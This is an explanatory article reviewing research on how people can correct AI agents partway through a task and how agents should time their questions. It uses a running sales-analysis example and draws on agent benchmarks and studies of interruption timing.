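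Suppose a problem normally takes six minutes of reasoning and the correction comes 90% of the way through. Restarting takes another six minutes, while inserting the correction takes up to 72 seconds at GPT-OSS's rate, a difference of nearly five minutes. If a wrong answer would set the writer back an hour, restarting is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of one by at least 8 percentage points. A smaller reduction is enough if she can work on her report in the meantime. Restarting 10% of the way through discards only 36 seconds of reasoning.

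Inserting a message while the model is reasoning suits a small addition or correction that leaves most of the reasoning usable. The person should say what the message replaces: "I asked for all sales, but I need shop sales only. Leave online orders out of every total." Restarting is safer when the correction changes the basis of the problem, or when the model has already ignored it once. The person should then edit the original request or open a new conversation, so that the old version doesn't remain in the model's context. Restarting doesn't undo anything the agent has already done, such as entering wrong totals in a shared spreadsheet.

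## When does a new instruction help or harm an agent's unfinished task?

A new instruction helps when it gives the agent information it needed but could not have known. In an April 2026 test of web agents, messages that corrected a mistake in the request raised the best model's success rate from 2% to 54%. But agents often keep using results based on the old instruction. When researchers changed something partway through programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 25% of its runs, compared with 67% when nothing changed. The best-supported way to change an unfinished task is to restate the whole request as it now stands and keep the work that is still valid.

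### Four things to update

When the writer tells the agent that only shops count, four things may have to change:

| What has to change | In the sales analysis |
|---|---|
| The goal | Add up sales in shops instead of all sales |
| The plan | Drop the chart that compares shops with the website |
| Results already computed | Recalculate every total that includes online orders |
| Things already altered in the world | Correct the shared spreadsheet and tell the colleague who copied figures from it |

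Her message contains only the new goal, so the agent has to work out the rest, including which work it can keep, such as the cleaned dates.

*When Users Change Their Mind*, which introduced the InterruptBench test, describes an agent that updated its goal but not the work it had already done. A user wanted to compare walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opened a map site, filled in the starting point and clicked "Go". The user then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a Pittsburgh art museum. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the site recalculate the routes before answering.

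### What InterruptBench found

InterruptBench has 165 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write a faulty first request for each task and a message that fixed it. The message could be an addition that supplies a missing detail, a revision that corrects a wrong one, or a retraction that removes an unnecessary one. Each of six models first worked from the faulty request alone. The researchers then replayed that run, by default up to 60% of its actions, inserted the message and let the model continue.

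These are the success rates without the message and with it, always judged against what the user finally wanted:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
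| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Retractions made the least difference. The researchers meant every message to be necessary, but agents that obeyed an extra condition still reached the right answer quite often.

Success rose steeply over the first ten or so actions after the message and then levelled off. On short web tasks like these, a person who has corrected an agent can probably tell within about ten actions whether the correction worked. Models tended to spend the most extra effort on tasks they failed with or without the message. On those tasks, Haiku wrote about 2,600 more tokens after an addition than without the message.

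Sometimes a message turned a success into a failure. Depending on the model, this happened in one to five of the 165 tasks with additions, at most two with revisions, and five to ten with retractions. The researchers call such cases rare for additions, but few runs succeeded even without the message. Across all models and message types, 335 runs succeeded without the message, and 70 of those, about a fifth, failed with it. Some of the 70 might have failed anyway, since a model's choices vary between runs. The study didn't check this by having the models continue a second time from the same point without the message.

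The researchers also tried sending up to three messages, each with more of the needed information. Opus succeeded in 5% of tasks with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Mistral improved only from 3% to 14%. DeepSeek fell from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three. The researchers suggest that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but DeepSeek's drop is a difference of one task.

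### Compared with the full request from the start

InterruptBench compares agents that receive a needed fact mid-task with agents that never receive it. The gains therefore show how valuable the information was, but not whether delivering it mid-task did harm. If the sales agent produces correct totals after the writer's message, the writer knows the message was worth sending, but not whether the agent would have done better had she mentioned shops at the start. To find out, researchers have to give some agents the full request at the start, which InterruptBench never does.

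*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 30 web tasks. Each model did the tasks both with every requirement given at the start and with some held back until it reached certain stages. Giving the requirements gradually improved the result in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in 40%. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol did better with gradual requirements and Opus 5.5 did worse. Most models also needed more actions, and Opus 5.5 needed 11 to 14 more per task.

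In programming, giving agents requirements in stages helped. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, had 12 models add features to existing software. The models completed 40% of tasks when they received all the requirements at once, 52% when the requirements came in stages, and 64% when a simulated user also reported faults. Each new message came after the agent had finished responding to the last one, so it didn't interrupt unfinished work. It also gave the agent another chance to work on the code, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, 11% of the requirements that had once been met were no longer met at a later check.

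In both comparisons, the user only added requirements. Agents do much worse when the user also takes requirements back. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 125 tasks such as writing programs and querying databases. The models fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when the final request came in a single message, but 18% to 26% when they had to piece it together from a dialogue in which the user replaced and withdrew many details. Even with the fewest changes, they solved only 29% to 45%.

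Dialogue length explains little of this loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.469 in a dialogue with changes, and 0.734 in an equally long dialogue without changes.

The loss also depends on the kind of task. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested models in conversations with six changes each, including new details, corrections and switches between tasks. GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on repairs to real code. Some other models, such as GPT 5.1, solved none of the code repairs under these conditions because they ran out of permitted tool calls.

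Adding a requirement usually leaves an agent's earlier work valid, but withdrawing one may mean removing work that was based on it. If a user asks an agent to count "all sales" and later writes "Count only shops", the new instruction replaces the old one, which told the agent to include online orders. It looks like an addition because the user hadn't mentioned shops before.

### How old conclusions survive

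A withdrawn detail can still influence the work after the agent stops using it directly. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent may already have drawn conclusions or made plans from the detail, and that these remain. Suppose the sales agent noticed a peak in November and planned a chart about it. If the peak came from online orders, the plan is now wrong, even though it doesn't mention them.

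Shortening the conversation doesn't reliably solve this, because a summary can keep the outdated conclusion along with the new instruction. Two existing tools that compress conversations scored 0.354 and 0.392 on the researchers' tasks, compared with 0.367 for the uncompressed conversation.

Outdated information can also come from the files and tools an agent is using. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved each agent's state partway through a programming task and continued from it twice, first with nothing changed and then with a change to something relevant, such as the code, the available tools, the goal or the evidence the agent was relying on. Both continuations share the same past, so if only the second fails, the change is the likely cause, although chance also plays a part.

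All 17 systems tested did worse after a change. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, fell from 62% to 18%. These gaps are partly due to stricter marking, because an agent facing a change also had to pass checks on how it recovered and whether it had looked at the current state. In some scenarios, nobody told the agent about the change, as would happen to the sales agent if the colleague in finance edited the spreadsheet without saying so.

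When the change made earlier evidence out of date, no system succeeded in both continuations. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the current evidence, then edited the code and never checked the evidence again. In another, a collaborator added a feature while the agent was fixing a bug. The agent used the feature at first but later removed it. All 39 original tests still passed, because tests written for the old task don't check whether someone's newer work is still there.

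### Restating the request

Agents do better with an up-to-date statement of what the user wants. Zhang and Cao's group built StateForge, a program that keeps a list of the current requirements and removes conclusions that depended on withdrawn ones. It raised a Qwen model's average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised the score to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 the model scored when given the task in a single message. Old material in the conversation therefore probably lowers performance even when the current requirements are clear. The format of the list may not matter much, since a plain recap that used as much computation did about as well as StateForge.

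The user can write the recap. In a separate test where the Qwen model used live tools, the dialogue lowered the model's partial-credit score by 0.103, but the difference disappeared when the user repeated the complete final request at the end.

Zhang and colleagues, in DynaRev, compared six ways of handling a change, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

| What happened when the request changed | Requirements met | Actions |
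|---|---|---|
| The agent carried on with the separate messages | 64.7% | 50 |
| One combined request replaced the separate messages | 71.8% | 45 |
| The agent lost the earlier interaction history but kept its place on the website | 64.8% | 54 |
| The same, with one combined request | 66.3% | 53 |
| The agent lost the history and started again in a fresh browser | 58.6% | 60 |
| The same, with one combined request | 52.5% | 62 |

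Combining the instructions and keeping everything else worked best. Starting again worked worst, partly because every run had to end within 100 actions, including those taken before the instructions changed. Without that limit, starting again might have met as many requirements, but it would have taken longer.

The case for clearing old history is mixed. In SWE-Shift, Huang and colleagues first notified five systems of the change, then showed them the current state, and then removed the dialogue from before the change. Together, these steps raised the share of tasks completed in both continuations by 6 to 9 percentage points, but only to 11% to 18%. Removing the old dialogue contributed most in four of the five systems.

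### Does it matter how late the change comes?

InterruptBench suggests that strong models handle late changes better than early ones. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when the new instruction came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%. The researchers conclude that larger models can reuse the work they have already done, while smaller models are hindered by it.

The evidence about smaller models is unreliable. In the table behind the claim, the rows for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical at the last three positions, including the results on each website, which looks like a copying error. Mistral's last row also matches Qwen's. Haiku scores 28% at the 60% point in this table but 37% to 38% in the paper's other results for that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit the pattern for large models, since it did best with the earliest message.

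SWE-Shift found the opposite for the strongest systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in both continuations 20 percentage points less often when the change came at the last three of nine positions than at the first three, and Fable 5.1 did so 15 points less often. A few weaker systems did slightly better with late changes. The results may differ because an InterruptBench message usually rescues a run that was going to fail, while a change in SWE-Shift can spoil one that was going well.

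Both studies also set the timing by counting actions, which is a poor measure of what the agent has achieved. DynaRev instead waits for a stage that any successful run must reach, such as completing the first search. These stages came 57% of the way through on average, but in nearly half of the tasks, the models reached the same stage more than 40 percentage points apart. At 60% of the way through, one agent might still be searching while another is about to place an order.

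The writer has little to gain by delaying a correction until a supposedly better point in the task, since the agent will usually do more work based on the old instruction while she waits.

### Interventions that do harm

People also step in when they have no new information, for instance because the agent seems slow. An experiment with automated interventions shows how this could backfire. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent would fail. When the critic predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

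The critic rated an example from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. Yet its interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to below 39% on a set of questions that required several facts. Two other models' success rates fell slightly or stayed the same.

An intervention can rescue a run that was failing, but it can also ruin one that was going to succeed:

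change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervening helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d), where p is the chance that the agent fails if left alone, r is the share of failing runs that intervening rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins.

In a pilot on simulated household chores, the small model Qwen-3-8B had p = 89%, r = 12% and d = 56%. Intervening should help, because p is above the break-even point of 0.56/0.68, or about 82%. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and d, an agent that failed only half the time would lose 22 points.

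On the question set, nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first or second step, when the agent already had the right answer. Undoing that step often led it to abandon the answer and start searching. Even a critic that intervened only on runs that were going to fail would have gained just 4 to 8 points, while letting the agent finish the task twice and keeping the better result could have gained 7 to 11.

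These were older and mostly weaker models, and the critic didn't tell them what was wrong. A message such as "shops only" contains the fact the agent lacks, so it should rescue far more runs and ruin fewer. The finding applies better to vague messages like "Are you sure about this?" If the writer has only a vague doubt, she can check the spreadsheet while the agent keeps working, and she should step in once she can say what is wrong.

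### Going back to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the task state that the agent can return to. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and its working environment together, so the two match. The system also keeps a record of earlier attempts, which the agent can use when it tries again.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent decides when to go back to an earlier point, and it returns with a note about what went wrong. It is instructed to do this when its recent actions repeat without progress, contradict something it has verified, or rest on an assumption it now thinks is wrong. A user's instruction that overturns an early assumption would meet the last condition.

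Restoring a checkpoint can't undo what the agent has done on outside services. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent transfers money, and its software then restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent makes the payment again with a new reference number, and the bank accepts it as a second transaction. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined five agent frameworks and found that even a perfectly restored checkpoint can combine files, assumptions and outside effects that never existed together.

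The agent therefore needs a record of its outside actions that isn't erased when it returns to a checkpoint. Some effects then need a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Planarian that saves local files and records a compensating action for each remote change. This works only if the outside service allows the compensating action. Such tools are still uncommon. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a way to roll back in only 27 of 435 works.

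### A procedure for changing the task

For the writer's correction, a safe change could go like this:

1. **Finish or undo the current operation.** If the agent is halfway through entering totals in the shared spreadsheet, it should complete the entry or reverse it, so that the sheet doesn't hold a mixture.
2. **Save the state.** The agent should copy its files and note everything it has sent or changed elsewhere.
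3. **List what the new instruction invalidates.** It should restate the full request, then trace which totals, charts, plans and messages depended on online orders.
4. **Redo those parts.** It should remove online orders from the data, rerun the totals and charts, and correct the spreadsheet. The cleaned dates can stay.
5. **Check the result.** It should reopen the spreadsheet, confirm that no total includes online orders, and make sure that the colleague's own edits are still there.
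6. **Continue from the corrected state.**

None of these studies tested the whole procedure. The evidence is strongest for restating the request, and the failures in SWE-Shift are a good reason to run the check after the last edit.

The way the message reaches the agent affects the first step. Like the OpenAI and GitHub products that queue messages, Claude Code can hold a user's message until the running tool calls finish. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a hard interruption instead discards the rest of the turn. The handbook recommends saying explicitly that no restart is needed. The writer could send this:

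> Count shop sales only, by financial quarter, for both years. This replaces my request for all sales. You don't need to start again. Keep the cleaned dates, but redo every total and chart that includes online orders.

She should use a hard interruption if the agent is about to do something she can't reverse, such as emailing the totals.

### When a restart is cheaper

Repairing unfinished work takes time too, because the agent has to find everything the change affects, redo it and check that no outdated work remains. Restarting makes sense when redoing the whole task would take less time.

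Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared the options on travel plans. When one flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable, the best model succeeded in 97.0% of cases by replanning the whole trip, and a conventional program succeeded in 96.8% by repairing the affected part. Successful repairs kept 93% of the original plan, compared with 65% for successful replans. A traveller who has already told friends when to meet would prefer the repair because it changes less of the plan.

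With two or three disruptions at once, replanning succeeded in 93% of cases and the repair program in 89%. A third method, in which a language model edited the plan piece by piece, succeeded in 67% to 76% of cases. It used 35,000 to 68,000 tokens per case, while replanning used fewer than 1,600. Changing a few details can therefore take far more computation than starting over. But the whole gap can't be attributed to editing, because the methods differ in many other ways, including that replanning left most of the work to a conventional solver.

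In the sales analysis, whether the agent should keep its work or restart depends on how much of that work used the old instruction. Leaving out online orders takes one filter and a rerun, so the agent should keep its work. If the writer discovers that she gave it the wrong company's sales file, the cleaning, totals and charts are all useless, and the agent should restart. A restart also makes sense when the agent has lost track of which results came from which version of the request. Even after a restart, the agent may be able to reuse its charting program on the right data.

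## Should an agent's questions be sent at once, held for a break or sent together?

An agent should usually post a quiet notice as soon as it has a question and let the person open it when she is ready. It should interrupt her outright only when waiting longer would lose her more time than a better moment would save. In experiments, better timing saved only a few seconds, so a long wait makes sense mainly when the agent has other work to do. Sending several questions together means fewer interruptions, but it can backfire when one answer changes the next question.

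### Four ways to deliver a message

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, distinguishes four methods. The agent's question about quarters could reach the writer by any of them:

| Method | Who or what sets the moment | The question about quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The sender | It covers her document until she answers |
| Negotiated | The person, after a short notice | A small notice appears, and she opens it when she likes |
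| Mediated | Software that monitors how busy she is | It appears when she seems to be free |
| Scheduled | A timetable | It appears on the hour with any other questions |

McFarlane tested the methods on 36 people playing a video game. Diplomats jumped from a building, and the player moved stretcher-bearers to bounce each one three times on the way to safety. Each four-and-a-half-minute round also included 80 small problems in matching shapes by colour or form. The problems covered the game while it kept running.

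In the immediate version, each problem appeared as soon as it arose. In the negotiated version, the screen flashed briefly, and the player could switch to the waiting problems and back at any time. In the mediated version, the program counted the diplomats on the screen and held problems back while there were several, up to a limit of about six problems. In the scheduled version, it delivered whatever had collected every 25 seconds. No method was best for everything:

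| Aim | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Switching between tasks least often | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Solving problems correctly | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Leaving few problems unsolved | Immediate or mediated | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Solving problems promptly | Immediate | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Pleasing the players | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

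McFarlane concludes that negotiation is the best method overall, unless small delays in dealing with the interruption are critical. Players used their freedom to wait for gaps in the game, but some let the problems pile up. They wouldn't leave the game while it was busy, and once they switched, they felt they had to solve every waiting problem before going back. An agent working for someone like this would wait a long time for an answer and then get several at once.

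Letting software choose the moment worked less well. Players did not save reliably more diplomats in the mediated version than in the immediate version. The program timed interruptions only by the number of diplomats on the screen, while a player could also see where they were. Better software might help more. *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction* reports that people resumed their main task faster when software coordinated the interruptions.

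Players also differed in which method they preferred. Of the 35 who gave a valid ranking, 17 ranked negotiation first, but five ranked it last, and at least five ranked each of the other methods first. A product that delivers agents' questions should therefore let people change the delivery method.

The poor result for scheduled delivery may not apply to the writer. In the game, about seven problems built up in each 25-second interval, and diplomats kept falling while the player solved them, whereas the writer's report doesn't change while she is away from it. McFarlane also warns that the results might differ if the two tasks depended on each other, as the writer's report and the agent's analysis do.

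### Holding a message, with a limit

Software that waits for a good moment needs a time limit, or a question could go unseen all afternoon. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005), studied this arrangement, called bounded deferral. For an agent's question, it would work like this:

1. The agent passes the question to a program on the person's computer, along with the longest time it can wait.
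2. If the person isn't busy, the program shows her the question at once.
3. If she is busy, the program holds the question and watches for a task boundary.
4. It shows her the question at the boundary or when the time runs out, whichever comes first.

*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a system that holds ordinary notifications until a break in the user's work. Every few seconds, it checks the last 30 seconds of activity on the computer and uses statistical models to classify the moment as a fine, medium or coarse boundary, or as no boundary. For a programmer, starting to compile the code is a fine boundary, moving to another file is a medium one, and leaving the code for a music player is a coarse one. An application might ask the system to hold a notification until the next medium boundary, but for no more than 300 seconds. Iqbal and Bailey suggest fine boundaries for urgent messages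 about the current task and coarse ones for messages of general interest.

An application can also ask Oasis to deliver a message at the coarsest boundary within the time limit. When a finer boundary comes first, Oasis estimates the chance that a coarser one will follow in the time left. Suppose the person reaches a medium boundary with 50 seconds left, and in six of 20 past cases a coarse boundary followed within 50 seconds. Oasis estimates the chance at 30% and delivers the message immediately if that is below a set threshold.

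*Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) found that people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications came at boundaries in their work than when they came immediately. The models detected boundaries reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling the three sizes of boundary apart. An agent that waits for a coarse boundary, such as the end of a section, might therefore ask its question at the end of a sentence instead.

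### How soon does a break come?

Breaks are frequent if a short pause counts as one. Horvitz and colleagues analysed records from 113 people in their organisation, Microsoft. Each person had set rules for when the computer should treat them as busy, based on their computer use and nearby conversation. Over three working days, the 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average.

Horvitz and colleagues treat the length of a busy spell as an upper limit on a message's wait, because the message can arrive partway through. This is true of any single spell, but the average message could wait longer than the average spell lasts, because more messages arrive during long spells than short ones. The spells lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, so messages that arrive at random moments of busy time would wait an average of (43² + 52²) / (2 × 43), or about 53 seconds.

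One study compared a week of two people's email with records of when each person was busy. Holding alerts for up to four minutes would have cut the number that arrived during busy spells from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to 0 for the other. This was a calculation from old records, so it doesn't show whether either person would have worked better. The end of a busy spell may also be a poor time to interrupt, since programmers have said they were often thinking hard when they stopped typing.

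*Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity as Indicators of Opportune Moments* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and Benford, 2011) tested the timing of interruptions in daily life. For two weeks, 20 people carried phones that sent them short tasks, 2,002 in all. People completed 74% of the tasks that came just after they had opened a text message, 72% of those that came after a call, and 66% of those that came at random times. They also dealt with tasks faster after a text message or call. But someone who has just finished a call already has the phone in hand, which may matter more than any break in their work.

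The kind of task mattered at least as much. People completed 78% of the multiple-choice questions, 72% of the tasks that required typing and 67% of those that required a photo. This is another reason for an agent to offer answers to choose from when it asks a question.

### When the alerts stop

The simplest way to protect someone from interruptions is to turn off alerts and let them check messages when they like. In Iqbal and Horvitz's *Notifications and Awareness* (2010), 20 office workers used email alerts as usual for one week and turned them off the next. They opened their email program on average 22 times an hour with alerts and 19 times without, which was not a reliable difference.

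Without alerts, twelve people opened it less often, by 41% on average, and eight opened it more often, by 131%. The researchers formed these groups according to how each person's checking had changed, so one group was bound to show a fall and the other a rise. Some of that change could be ordinary week-to-week variation, so the split alone doesn't show that silence helps some people concentrate and makes others keep checking. The survey afterwards does support a real difference, since seven of the 18 people who replied said they had checked more and six said they had checked less.

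All but one of those 18 wanted the alerts back. They had switched to their email immediately after only about a quarter of the alerts, an average that excludes four people who never did. They mostly used alerts to decide whether a message could wait. One person got more done without alerts but also forgot to check email and then had "a ton of email to catch up on".

*Beyond the Buzz* (2025) provides stronger evidence about phone checking because it reports a randomized trial with 205 people. Turning off notifications for a week did not change how often they checked their phones or how long they used them, but it did increase their fear of missing out.

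### Batches of notifications

Delivering messages in batches is a compromise between constant alerts and none. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), randomly assigned 237 people in India to one of four arrangements for two weeks. Their phones delivered notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9am, 3pm and 9pm) or never. People could still open any app to look for messages. These are some of the average ratings from their daily and weekly surveys:

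| Rating | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Productive (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Stressed (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Anxious (1 to 7) | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Missing important notifications (1 to 7) | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

When notifications came in three batches a day, people felt more attentive, more productive and less stressed than with the usual delivery, but they worried more about missing something. (The paper's abstract mentions both higher and lower productivity, but the results show only an increase.) With no notifications, people were more anxious and no more attentive. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but otherwise made no reliable difference.

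These benefits are less certain than they look because Fitz and colleagues tested more than two dozen outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they left out the 31% of participants who completed too few surveys. The productivity ratings also measure how productive people felt, not how much they got done.

Three batches a day would work badly for an agent's questions, because one that arose just after 9pm would wait until 9am, and the analysis might stall all night. Hourly batches would be more practical, but they did people little good.

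If an agent stays silent, the writer also can't tell whether it is working or waiting for her. A line in the corner of her screen, such as "One question, needed by 11:00", would show her without covering her document. This combines negotiation with a time limit, since she can open the question whenever she likes and it comes to the front at 11:00. None of these studies tested such a notice for an agent's questions, but it fits what people said they valued about email alerts.

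### How long should the agent wait?

Somebody has to choose the time limit. Iqbal and Bailey assume that a notification is equally useful at any moment before its limit. That may be true of a reminder about a talk, but an agent's question usually becomes less useful with every minute. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, treat the wait as a decision problem and describe kinds of cost function for which simple tests can find the best wait.

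A simple version is enough here. The agent should wait for the next break if

w × T < S

where T is the time until the break in minutes, w is the expected loss from each minute of waiting, and S is the time the person saves if the question comes at the break. Both w and S count minutes of the person's time.

Suppose the question about quarters takes the writer eight minutes now, including the time she may drift off to her email, but only four at the end of her section, in 15 minutes. The saving is four minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and the right choice depends on how fast the loss builds up:

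| Expected loss per minute of waiting | Loss over 15 minutes | Saving | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 minutes | 2.25 minutes | 4 minutes | Wait |
| 0.8 minutes | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | Ask now |

The lower figure might apply if the agent continues with a guess that has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the writer would need 45 seconds to fix each minute of work on the wrong quarters (0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15). The higher figure might apply if the agent is filling in the shared spreadsheet, and she would need four minutes to sort out each minute of wrong entries with her colleague (0.20 × 4 = 0.8). The break-even rate is 4/15, or about 0.27 minutes of loss per minute.

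The break may also not come in time. If the agent waits 15 minutes and then has to interrupt her anyway, the wait has only lost time. At the lower rate, the break has to be at least 56% likely for waiting to be worthwhile, because 2.25 is 56% of 4. If she is still writing after 15 minutes, the agent should redo the calculation from that point and ignore the time already lost.

Waiting may also make the question unnecessary. If the agent has a 25% chance of finding the answer in last year's report within those 15 minutes, waiting saves her another minute on average, a quarter of the four minutes she would have spent on the question at the break.

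Four minutes is a generous estimate of the saving, though, because the experiments on timing found savings of only about five seconds. If waiting saves five seconds, the agent should wait no more than 33 seconds at the lower rate of loss and six seconds at the higher one. Waiting could save minutes only if people drift off less after a break, which is untested. The writer may also accept some loss to avoid the annoyance of a badly timed question, and she can raise S to account for this.

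### What the agent does while it waits

The expected loss depends largely on what the agent does in the meantime:

| The agent's choice | What waiting loses | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The task finishes later | Any further step would be hard to undo |
| Do work that doesn't depend on the answer | Almost nothing until that work runs out | There is such work to do |
| Proceed on a stated assumption | The work it has to redo if the assumption is wrong | One answer is likely, and the work is easy to undo |

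An agent should normally hold a question while it has work that doesn't depend on the answer. If cleaning the data will keep it busy until 11:00, a question that comes up at 10:30 can wait half an hour with almost no loss. After 11:00 the loss rises sharply because the agent has no other work to do, so it should ask by then.

Stopping can be harmless too if the writer doesn't need the charts until tomorrow. But if she needs them in an hour, having the agent sit idle for 15 minutes could leave her no time to check them.

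When an agent runs out of work that doesn't depend on the answer, making an assumption it can undo is often better than stopping. Suppose the answer takes 15 minutes to arrive, and the agent meanwhile draws the charts by financial quarter in a separate file, with an 80% chance that this is right. It loses no time if it is right, and if it is wrong, it discards the work and finishes about when it would have if it had stopped. The average delay is therefore three minutes, plus a little time to undo the work, compared with 15 minutes for stopping.

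That works only if the agent can discard everything it based on the assumption. It should record which totals and charts depend on the assumption, because agents often keep conclusions from an instruction that no longer applies. It should also tell the writer about the assumption when it asks the question. If the charts are already finished, she may be tempted to accept the agent's guess without checking which quarters the finance department uses.

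### Sending questions together

A question takes the writer eight minutes, including six allowed for drifting off. Two unrelated questions therefore take 16 minutes if the agent asks them separately. If she deals with both in one visit, she may drift off only once, so batching them takes about 10 minutes.

Sending questions together means holding the first until the second comes up, so the deferral rule applies here as well. Holding the first question for 20 minutes is worthwhile at the lower rate, where it loses three minutes, but not at the higher rate, where it loses 16. The agent also needs a good reason to expect a second question.

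Batching can fail when the questions depend on each other. Suppose the agent asks, in one message, whether to include gift card sales and whether to date them by when customers bought the cards or when they spent them. The writer thinks about both and replies that gift card sales should stay out of the totals. That makes the second question irrelevant and raises a new one, whether to count goods bought with gift cards. She has spent 10 minutes on the batch and will spend another eight on the new question, for a total of 18. Asking one question at a time would have taken 16.

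The agent should first ask about the point that affects the others, then follow up while she is still looking at its window. That way, the follow-up adds only the two minutes she needs to answer it, for a total of 10. To follow up within seconds, the agent should work out the likely next questions before it sends the first. If there are only one or two, it can put them in the same message, such as "Should I include gift cards? If so, should I date them by purchase or by use?"

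### Several agents and one person

Agents that each follow the deferral rule can still overload a person they all work for. If four agents hold their questions until the writer finishes her section, she gets all four at once. They could also interrupt her four times while she is writing, if their time limits run out separately before then.

A shared queue can prevent both, but its questions need an order. Wang and colleagues proved that scoring each question by itself can't always find the best order. In the simplest case, where each question takes a fixed time to answer and causes loss at a constant rate while it waits, the writer loses least by dividing each question's rate of loss by its answering time and starting with the highest result.

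For example, the sales question takes her two minutes to answer and loses 0.15 minutes for each minute it waits. Another agent asks her to compare three hotels, which takes 10 minutes, and its question loses 0.4 minutes per minute. If she answers the sales question first, the hotel question waits two minutes and loses 0.8 minutes. If she starts with the hotels, the sales question waits 10 minutes and loses 1.5 minutes. She should start with the sales question, even though the hotel question loses more for each minute it waits.

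When an urgent question interrupts the writer, the queue could show her that question in full and only a count of the rest, and let her decide whether to continue. Once she has been interrupted, the other questions add little beyond the time she needs to answer them. But if she saw them all, she might feel obliged to keep answering until she lost her train of thought, as some of McFarlane's players felt obliged to finish every problem once they had seen one.

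### When should the person's message reach the agent?

A person's messages to an agent can also wait in a queue. Current coding agents, including those from OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, mostly deliver these messages between steps. The person can instead stop the agent, or wait until its turn ends before sending the message.

Unlike a person, a model doesn't lose its place when interrupted, but there is still a reason to wait, because stopping it in the middle of an action could leave a shared spreadsheet half updated.

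A step often takes only seconds, so waiting for its end loses little. But a step can also be a program that runs for 20 minutes, and a correction sent at the start could then wait the full 20. The same comparison applies as before. The writer should let the step finish if the expected loss during the rest of it is smaller than the trouble of stopping it halfway:

| The writer's message | When it should take effect | Reason |
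|---|---|---|
| "Don't send the totals to finance" | At once, by stopping the agent | The agent can't take back an email |
| "Count shop sales only" | After the current step | The delay is usually short, and the spreadsheet stays consistent |
| "Make the charts blue" | Any time before the agent finishes | Nothing else depends on the colour |

Batching tends to help when messages go from the person to the agent. If the writer sends "shops only" and then remembers that customers can collect online orders in shops, the agent may receive two messages that seem to conflict. One message that states the whole request is safer, as Zhang and colleagues found on web tasks. If her first message is still in the queue and the product lets her edit it, she should edit it instead of sending another.

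A question can also become unnecessary while the agent is holding it. For example, the agent may be waiting to ask about refunds on online orders when the writer tells it to leave those orders out. The agent should therefore compare each waiting question with everything she has sent since it wrote the question, and drop or rewrite it if necessary. If she replies "yes" to a question from 10:00 after the agent has asked another, the agent could apply her answer to the wrong one, so the software should attach each reply to the question she was reading.

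## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

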